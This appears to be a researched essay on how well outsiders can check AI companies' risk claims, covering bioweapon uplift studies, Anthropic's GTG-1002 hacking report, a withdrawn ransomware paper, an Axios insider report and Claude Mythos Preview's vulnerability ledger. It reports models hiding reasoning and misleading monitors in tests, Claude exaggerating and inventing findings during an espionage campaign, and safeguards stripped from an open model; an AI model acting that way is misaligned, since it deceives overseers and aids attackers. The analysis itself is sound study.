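RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had the best-documented influence on the order. Its president, Jason Matheny, said publicly that RAND had helped draft it. Senator Ted Cruz demanded details in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The letter cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the testing and reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also claimed that the order included all six measures that Jeff Alstott of RAND had recommended to Congress that September. One of the six, in *Alstott Testimony*, concerned large computing clusters capable of training powerful AI.

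Cruz's letter is partisan and mainly accuses the Biden administration of wanting to censor speech. It does not mention Anthropic's study, but it notes that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. The study's results could therefore easily have reached the people drafting the order. But Matheny had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023, months before Amodei testified, and RAND might well have recommended the same measures without the study.

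There were also private briefings. Amodei testified that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials and researchers, "all of whom found our results disquieting". In 2023, Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes in a small black box to the White House grounds. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration vividly showed what a chatbot could say, but it could not show whether a novice would manage the assembly or whether an expert like Casagrande could have compiled the same list from a library.

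The demonstration was still being cited in 2026. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for Time, Hersman and Nelson (2026) wrote that it had shown officials how quickly AI "had collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons.

Other supposed signs of influence rest only on timing and don't show that Amodei's forecast led to the order. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons" two days after the order, and a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center discusses the forecast and the order in the same paragraph. The evidence supports only the conclusion that warnings about biology as a group helped shape the order, and that Anthropic's unpublished study was one of them, though how much it contributed is unknown.

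The warnings also entered the debate on *open models*, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic suggested in its blog post that criminals might extract dangerous knowledge from a sufficiently capable open model if one were released. Semafor found that people repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open release. It also mentioned an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, who had looked up the citations in one policy paper making this argument and found the evidence unconvincing.

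### What the published studies found

The 2023 and 2024 studies used models that are now obsolete. They are useful here mainly because they show what lawmakers could have known at the time.

In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) that the chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave advice about later steps. No comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

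Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). Participants in a hackathon put openly malicious requests to both versions. The ordinary version usually refused. The other, which the team had retrained to remove its safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining a dangerous virus. The study is good evidence that people can remove the safeguards from an open model. To find out whether that makes an attack easier, the team would also have needed a group with no model.

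RAND ran the first substantial comparison of that kind, with help from Gryphon. Small teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some using the internet alone and some also using a language model. In his December 2023 statement, Casagrande told senators that, in preliminary results, the teams with a model had planned the operational side of the attack significantly better, but the scientific side showed no significant difference. RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, came out the following month. Its main result was that the overall viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

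The two accounts are compatible, because one part of a plan can improve without a noticeable change in the overall score, but they would give a senator quite different impressions. The experiment had only a dozen main teams, four of which worked without a model, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. RAND did not name the models it tested, so the result is hard to apply to any particular product.

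OpenAI's study of GPT-4 followed within days and found small, statistically insignificant gains. Marcus objected to the correction OpenAI had applied for testing many outcomes at once. Without a correction, if a team tests ten independent outcomes and the model affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten outcomes has to be significant at the 0.5% level.

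A team that might announce whichever outcome looked best needs this correction. But it is too strict when the outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are, and it makes real effects easier to miss. A company that corrects too little in a drug trial may sell a useless drug, while one that corrects too much in a test for danger may overlook the danger. Marcus was right that the choice made a reassuring finding more likely, although the uncorrected result would also have been far from conclusive.

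Headlines expressed more certainty than the data supported. Semafor reported OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. "At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result doesn't establish. Readers would need the top of the confidence interval, which may be far above the average in a study with 25 people in each group.

These studies all measured answers or plans. Two later ones tested novices in a laboratory, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had expected chatbots to be least useful. The Los Alamos study of 2025 had ten participants, too few to support a firm conclusion. In the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

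So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6% in the group without AI, the rate with AI would have had to reach roughly 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, according to the standard formula. Individual tasks had higher success rates and so provide more information. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was significant. In a secondary analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect.

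This is the best public evidence on whether AI helps novices with the practical work, and it counts against the boldest claims made in 2023. Only four of the 77 people using the chatbots finished. Far more should have finished if chatbots had removed the main obstacles for beginners by mid-2025, when these models were current. The result is weaker evidence about smaller effects, trained scientists and newer models.

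### What developers now report

AI developers have become more worried in their assessments of their models. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its models had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but judged that they still fell short of its thresholds for substantial risk (*Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, 2025). That June, OpenAI warned that its coming models would carry a higher risk of helping people to develop biological weapons (Nolan, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, Fortune, 2025).

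In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its leading models as "High" in biological capability, a grade that triggers stricter safeguards and is meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the step a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of such a capability. At that point the grade meant that OpenAI could no longer confidently rule out the danger, so it does not prove that AI can help novices make weapons.

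Anthropic has since found that its September 2026 model reaches the company's threshold for help with known weapons, but not its higher threshold for novel weapons. Outsiders can check that Anthropic made this classification and judge whether the published test scores seem to support it. To check the finding itself, they would need the test questions, the transcripts and the reasoning Anthropic's staff used to combine many separate results into one verdict. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict the finding, because a model released more than a year later may be much more capable, and a company's threshold need not refer to complete novices in a laboratory.

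Individual experts who have seen the evidence also speak publicly, but withhold some details. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) reports the account of David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, he said, the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it. At Relman's request, the newspaper withheld the pathogen's name and other specifics. His account deserves more weight than a company's press release, because he is a specialist who put his name to it. But as in the red-teaming of 2023, the evidence is that an expert read a model's answers and found them alarming, which doesn't show what a less knowledgeable person could do with those answers.

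### Was the forecast right?

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast is hard to score. "A substantial risk" could mean 20% or 60%, and at 20% the event would usually not happen even if the forecast were sound. Anthropic never published the list of missing pieces, so nobody outside the company can count how many the models now fill in. The forecast also applied only if companies did not add safeguards, and the leading ones have added them.

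Developers can reduce that last difficulty by testing versions of their models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic could put Casagrande's original questions to such a version and publish the percentage of correct answers for 2023 and 2026 without publishing the questions. A rise from 50 to 95 percent, for example, would give outsiders fair evidence for the part of the forecast about knowledge.

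The public evidence mostly supports Amodei's forecast about knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports describe the progress he expected, and its threshold for known weapons is at least close to what he meant by filling in the missing pieces. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the forecast, set the threshold, and judged when its model had crossed it.

He also predicted that better models "could greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large attack. The laboratory trial found no sign of this among novices using models from mid-2025, when the forecast period began. No comparable public trial has tested models from the end of that period. The absence of an attack would not refute the prediction either, since an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, and the safeguards may have worked. Casagrande's suggestion that models able to truly help an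 attacker might exist within a year looks too early, although he too said only that it might happen.

Later forecasts are easier to check. In July 2026, Axios reported on a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12% by 2030, and above 20% without efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These estimates are still opinions, but they have a date and a definition of the event.

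### Would the data have changed policy?

This case clearly satisfies the first of the four premises in the argument about policy distortion, because Anthropic claimed more than outsiders could check. The second is at least partly true, since senators believed the warning and people who shared the concern helped to write the executive order. The third is harder to support.

If Anthropic had published its scores in July 2023 with a proper comparison showing little or no uplift, the White House would have learned that current models added little to a search engine, which Anthropic had more or less said already. The case for acting rested on the forecast, and a comparison of 2023 models could not have refuted it. Most of the order's biological provisions were also meant to gather information, such as developers' test results and official assessments of the risk. A government that knew the present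 danger was small but feared rapid growth would have had good reason to request the same information.

The strictest threshold in the order also did not follow from Anthropic's study. The threshold applied to models trained on biological sequences, which are specialised tools for designing molecules, whereas Anthropic had studied a chatbot.

The provision on synthetic DNA is even less likely to have been distorted. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his own Executive Order 14292 renewed the funding condition, and his AI Action Plan later proposed enforcing it, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The screening rule survived both a change of president and the revocation of the AI order that contained it, so it probably never depended on one company's red-teaming.

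The warnings could more plausibly have harmed open models, because a ban on releasing them would have been damaging and hard to reverse. No federal ban followed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, reviewed the question as the executive order required. In July 2024 it recommended monitoring open models without restricting them, because there was not enough evidence on the risk they added. The lack of data therefore seems to have prevented the measure that critics of the warnings most feared. If open models turn out to be dangerous, people who favored restrictions will be able to call this decision complacent.

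Titus had warned the Senate forum that needless restrictions could slow the development of medicines and food, and that underestimating the danger could let the technology advance with no means of measuring it. He asked for a baseline so that officials could see how much AI added to existing risks. A large laboratory comparison did not appear until February 2026, more than two and a half years after Amodei's testimony. If Anthropic had stated prominently in 2023 that nobody had done such a comparison, Congress or the White House might have paid for one much sooner. This delay is the most plausible harm from the way Anthropic presented its findings, although nobody can show that officials would have spent the money.

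Policy then shifted towards neglect of biological security. By the end of Biden's term as many as 30 people at the White House worked on it, former officials said in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted that expertise, and by August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again as officials grew more afraid of AI. The politics of the time suggest that better data would not have protected the team. In his letter, a fair sample of Republican objections to Biden's order, Cruz complained about vague "harms", censorship and RAND's donors. He did not ask for an uplift trial, and publishing one would have answered only the complaint about vagueness.

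The companies continue to warn officials directly. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported that the heads of the three companies jointly warned Congress about AI and biological weapons in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, described several recent briefings on biological risk involving OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. Officials at such briefings can now ask how people with the model compared with people who had only the internet, a question that no published trial supported when Amodei gave his warning in 2023.

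## Reports of AI-run hacking and warnings from unnamed insiders

A break-in leaves traces on the victims' computers, unlike an expert's alarm at a chatbot's answers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which it claimed its model Claude had done most of the hacking. Security researchers looked for such traces in the report and found none.

### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

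Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September that year. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts involved, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

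Most of the attention went to Anthropic's estimate that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Some journalists got basic facts wrong. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the number of targets. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* made the opposite mistake, saying that the attack had been prevented. Anthropic had published the correct information, so more data would not necessarily have helped, although an exact number of breaches instead of "a handful"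 would have been harder to overlook.

### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, the hackers' system made several requests per second, far more than anyone could type. This is good evidence that software was running the operation. But a program that people had written in advance could also send requests that fast, so the pace alone is not enough to determine how many of the decisions Claude made.

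Anthropic also did not explain whether the percentage referred to tasks, hours, requests or something else. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the working time was between 86% and 99%.

The share also depends on when the counting starts. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the whole system was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that people had done this. Suppose a group of hackers spends 200 hours building such a framework and then attacks 30 targets. On each target Claude works for four hours and a person for 15 minutes, making 120 hours for Claude and 7.5 for the operators:

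- Claude's share of the attacks alone: 120 / 127.5 ≈ 94%
- Claude's share including the construction: 120 / 327.5 ≈ 37%

Both figures are accurate. The higher one is more useful for estimating what a second campaign would require, since the group can reuse its framework, and the lower one for judging whether a beginner could do the same thing.

Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is closer to a measure of uplift, but Anthropic published no comparison to support it. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raised the question of whether the hackers might have broken into more targets by conventional methods, which Anthropic did not answer in its account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these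 models than everyone else could.

His objection is weaker than it looks, because researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack (where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment). Their work was some independent evidence of AI's general ability to automate attacks, though there was none for Anthropic's percentage.

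### The missing indicators

An *indicator of compromise* is a trace that helps defenders recognise an attack, such as the address of a server the hackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The fingerprint is a hash, the same kind of short code that a hash commitment uses. A hospital's security staff can check whether the same hackers have been on their machines by comparing the fingerprints of their files with those on a list of indicators and searching their connection records for the listed addresses.

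Indicators also let outsiders check the report. If another security company had seen one of the listed servers in an earlier attack, it could support or dispute the link to China. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, expected a report of this kind to include domain names, file hashes and the names of the tools, but Anthropic's had none of these. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on and suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being "called out". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the company did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

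The Stack contrasted this with a report the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also believed that a group linked to China was using language models, but it listed indicators and described the signs behind its conclusion, including decisions that made no sense. It acknowledged that no single sign could prove the use of AI.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. This can be reasonable, because hackers can also use a public list to learn which of their servers defenders have found. But private sharing doesn't help a small company without such an agreement, and the public can't see what was shared.

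Anthropic's supporters could also argue that there was little worth listing. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on openly available tools that legitimate security testers also use, so searching for signs of those tools would mostly set off false alarms. Beaumont himself thought existing defences would probably catch the tools. If he was right, leaving out the indicators did little harm to security teams and mainly hurt people who wanted to check the story. Still, Klein's reply implies that Anthropic did have indicators to list, and a hacker's server can be distinctive even if the hacker uses common tools.

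A full list would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because traces on a victim's network can show that someone broke in but rarely whether a person or a model chose the next step. That evidence is in Anthropic's records of what the hackers asked and what Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the output was. Anthropic's announcement gave only a rough figure for human involvement, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", as Ars Technica reported. Anthropic could have published a table of interventions and failures for each intrusion without teaching anyone to hack.

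The evidence for Chinese involvement came out mostly in Klein's interview. He mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday. The timetable is weak evidence because Singapore and Perth share Beijing's time zone, though the holiday narrows it down a little. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Klein described them only in general terms and said there was more he could not disclose.

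Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, when they had their own private models. She suggested they wanted to be seen. That is possible but difficult to test, because the theory could fit the hackers' behavior whether or not they tried to hide.

### How lawmakers and Anthropic followed it up

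Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded publicly to news of the attack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic's report called for companies to share information about threats, improve detection and strengthen their safeguards. It did not ask for the kind of law LeCun described.

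A senator's alarm also doesn't mean that policy has changed. The missing data could have distorted a law only if a lawmaker would want a different law depending on whether Claude did 90% of the work or 50%. Either way, if Anthropic's basic account is true, hackers used a commercial AI model to attack government agencies. The details matter more to someone deciding how urgent the problem is, or whether unskilled criminals could soon do the same.

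Anthropic gave outsiders more to check the following year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian spying operation against Ukrainian and other European targets. The report names the malicious programs, gives an alias one of the operators used, and has a section headed "Indicators of compromise". It also links the operation to a group that others had already described publicly, and to a method of attack that Microsoft had reported in July. Microsoft had its own view of the attacks, and the GTG-1002 report lacked a second source of this kind.

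The claims about AI's role are still hard to check. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all the work in one criminal group's intrusion, but again gave no count. It also claimed that the way of working it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But it said it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so readers cannot infer how common such attacks are. It also now attributed the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which is more cautious than its original description, though it used the same word for several other groups.

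### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

The GTG-1002 report may be entirely accurate, but outsiders don't have the data to check. A paper on ransomware from the same year included enough data for readers to check its main claim, and the data did not support it.

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated 10 April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks. The paper attributes 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management's cybersecurity programme and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

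The paper listed eight groups that its authors believed used AI and counted every attack by those groups as "AI-driven", whether or not the attack itself involved AI. By that method, if a group once used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, all its attacks that year would be counted.

The total has a problem as well. A later table in the paper lists the ten leading "AI-associated" ransomware groups, with their attacks by year. The figures for 2024 add up as follows:

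- The eight groups counted as using AI: 815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272
- The other two groups, Play and Medusa: 340 + 199 = 539
- All ten groups: 2,272 + 539 = 2,811

The attacks by all ten groups add up to exactly the number that the authors give for all recorded attacks. The 80% appears to be eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks, with attacks by everyone else left out. Since the authors describe all ten groups as associated with AI, their method should have produced 100%, which would have made the mistake obvious.

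The evidence that these groups used AI was also thin. For four of the eight, which account for three quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the list of groups cites only CISA advisories. According to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is an article whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence that Akira used AI in its 314 attacks in 2024. Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

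Journalists repeated the claim before specialists criticized it. TechRadar, for example, ran an article headlined *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. In late October, more than six months after the date on the paper, Beaumont called the claim "absolutely ridiculous" and said that he monitored many of the groups and knew that what it said about them was untrue. TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward* (2025) that MIT Sloan then took the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated. Michael Siegel, the lead author, said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That is a reasonable aim, but the original title would have led readers to think someone had already measured it.

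The paper was aimed more at executives than legislators, so it was most likely to harm company budgets. A firm that believed the 80% figure might have bought AI defences before fixing weak passwords and untested backups. The paper was discredited because it included its counts and sources, which Beaumont could check. If the list of groups had been withheld for security reasons, he could have said only that the number sounded wrong.

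### Two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios on a warning from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. They described models that were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors. The report named no witnesses and gave no counts.

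According to the article's headline, the models were "too powerful to ever release", but not all the sources went that far. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources gave both test results and forecasts. Hidden reasoning is a test result, and the supporting data would include how many tests the companies ran, how often it happened and how the evaluators recognised it. One researcher forecast that much smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

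Mills also pointed to public signs of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face hack. The proof is evidence of mathematical ability and has little to do with controlling AI. The hack is much better evidence for what the sources feared, and outsiders have since investigated it, so readers do not have to rely on the sources' accounts.

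The dispute inside the companies is probably real, given the number of sources, but anonymous testimony is much weaker evidence about the models themselves. An employee can know about the dispute without having run the tests. Worried employees are also probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. If the two companies had 5,000 technical staff between them, 25 sources would be 0.5% of them, which could not show how widespread the worry was.

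The number of sources also matters less than the number of separate observations behind them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is out of control, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose too that an employee's warning is twice as likely if the model really is out of control as if it isn't. One warning then doubles the odds:

- One observation: odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%
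- Three independent observations: odds of 8 to 9, or about 47%

If three employees have all read the same internal memo, however, they are passing on one observation, and the reader should stay near 18%. With 24 independent observations, the reader would be practically certain. Readers of the Axios article cannot tell how many of the sources saw something for themselves. Outsiders also cannot question the sources, as they could question David Relman, who gave his name.

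Lawmakers reacted the same day. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Casar's request suits the evidence better because it would produce more evidence. In a hearing, closed if necessary, members of Congress could ask each employee what they had seen, in how many tests, and who else was there. Schatz could reply, with support from Price's argument about a low bar for action, that harm may come before a hearing does. But the article alone gives legislators little help in choosing an action, since the insiders disagreed on whether to fix the models, keep them private or stop making them.

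The companies did not offer figures either. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. These answers are compatible with the sources' account, but they neither confirm nor deny that any particular model had escaped control in a test.

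As one remedy, some insiders wanted the companies to restrict their most capable models to internal use, but Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also make the evidence harder to get, because an unreleased model might never have a system card and outside researchers would have no product to test. The public would then depend even more on employees who are willing to talk.

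## Claude Mythos Preview and the thousands of undisclosed software flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic also published hash commitments, short codes that would let outsiders check some of its secret evidence later. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, reports that Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before other developers had similar models.

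### The claim and the sample behind it

Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws of "high" or "critical" severity, the top two of four commonly used grades. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a few in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. They withheld most of the others because the people who maintain the programs had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

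The model had graded the severity of the flaws itself. Professional security contractors checked 198 of its reports and chose the same grade in 89% of cases and a grade within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

A sample of 198 reports is large enough to give a 95% interval of about 85% to 93% around the 89% agreement rate. But that interval is valid only if Anthropic picked the reports at random, and its practice was to send contractors the flaws it considered most severe. Its team had also concentrated on memory errors, partly because automated tools can confirm them almost perfectly. Contractors may agree with the model less often about other kinds of flaw. Seeing the model's grade first could also have influenced the contractors'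 grades.

Suppose a model reports 5,000 severe flaws. It grades 90% correctly among the 1,000 that are easy to check, but only 50% among the other 4,000. Contractors who look at 198 of the easy ones will find that about 90% are correct. The figure for the whole collection is much lower:

- (900 + 2,000) / 5,000 = 58%

A bigger sample of easy flaws would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

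### How a hash commitment works

A toy version shows how these commitments work. A locksmith finds a fault in a bank's building. She wants to be able to prove that she found it first, but she doesn't want to help burglars before the bank repairs it. Her secret report is a single word naming the faulty part, DOOR. She gives each letter its number in the alphabet, multiplies that by the letter's place in the word, and adds up the results:

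- DOOR: (4 × 1) + (15 × 2) + (15 × 3) + (18 × 4) = 151

She publishes the number 151. After the bank repairs the door, she publishes the word DOOR, and anyone can repeat the sum to check that it gives 151. If the fault had turned out to be in the roof, she could not have claimed to have known it, because ROOF gives 117.

This sum is too simple for real use because the locksmith could look for another word that also gives 151, and a burglar could try the names of parts of the building until one matched. Anthropic used SHA-3, a standard function that turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-3 code or to reconstruct a long document from its code. A burglar could still guess a one-word report, so the document in a real commitment has to be too long or too random to guess.

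The locksmith's number proves that she wrote DOOR before the repair and has not changed it since. It doesn't prove that the door was faulty, that a burglar could have got through it, or that she left no worse fault out of her report. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the same limit when they wrote that the files behind their codes "could be empty".

The 15 codes they published in April covered less than 1% of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic claimed to have found. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Security researchers often set deadlines of this kind. A flaw that Anthropic has found but not reported has no deadline, because the 135 days begin with the report.

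In May, Anthropic added a *disclosure ledger*, a public list with one code for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). With commitments alone, the locksmith could publish separate codes for DOOR, ROOF and VENT and later reveal only the word that proved right. The ledger guards against this because Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries on it, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the errors.

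The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the codes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the code. A code proves to an outsider only that the document existed by the time the code became public. Independent records help establish when that was. On 23 May, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, told a public mailing list that the ledger had 1,611 entries (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). His message does not include the codes, but anyone who saved the page that day can check whether Anthropic has changed them.

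### How governments responded

The first known response came on the day of the announcement, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for most of the details, but Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

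It is therefore well documented that Mythos prompted the meeting, but not that the published figure of thousands of flaws did. Anthropic said it had discussed the model with US officials before the announcement, so Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public did. The meeting was also a little less dramatic than its timing suggests, since many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry gathering.

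Other regulators followed within days. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April to discuss the risks raised by Mythos, and that the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers.

A broader US policy came only on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It created a clearing house at the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also invited AI developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Both parts are voluntary for companies. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, the White House cancelled a signing planned for 21 May after technology executives objected, and cut the early-access period from the 90 days in an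 earlier draft.

The order is less directly connected to Mythos than the bank meeting was. The CSIS analysts wrote that the order "has its roots in" the model, but they also mentioned a rival OpenAI model with similar abilities. The best account of how Mythos led to the order is Mueller's (2026) *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Her unnamed sources said banks had warned Bessent that advanced models could endanger the systems banks use to send one another money. He then moved the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped to shape the order. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained the order by citing models' ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits, which Anthropic had claimed Mythos could do.

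Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), changed little. It opens with praise for the country's refusal to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". CSIS pointed out that most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Hassett had earlier raised the possibility of licensing AI models like medicines, but the administration dropped the idea.

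### From candidates to patches

Anthropic's counts have changed a good deal since April. The table's May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and its November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
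| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Someone who wants to defend or attack Anthropic can pick a suitable percentage from the November column:

- Valid findings among those reviewed: 6,009 / 6,376 ≈ 94.2%
- Patches among reported flaws: 629 / 5,087 ≈ 12.4%
- Patches among all candidates: 629 / 37,966 ≈ 1.7%

The 94.2% is the share of the model's findings that were right, among those people checked. The other two figures depend heavily on how quickly people can check, report and repair flaws. If an inspector finds 100 leaking pipes and the plumber has time to mend only two, the other 98 still leak. The 1.7% therefore doesn't mean 98.3% of the candidates are false.

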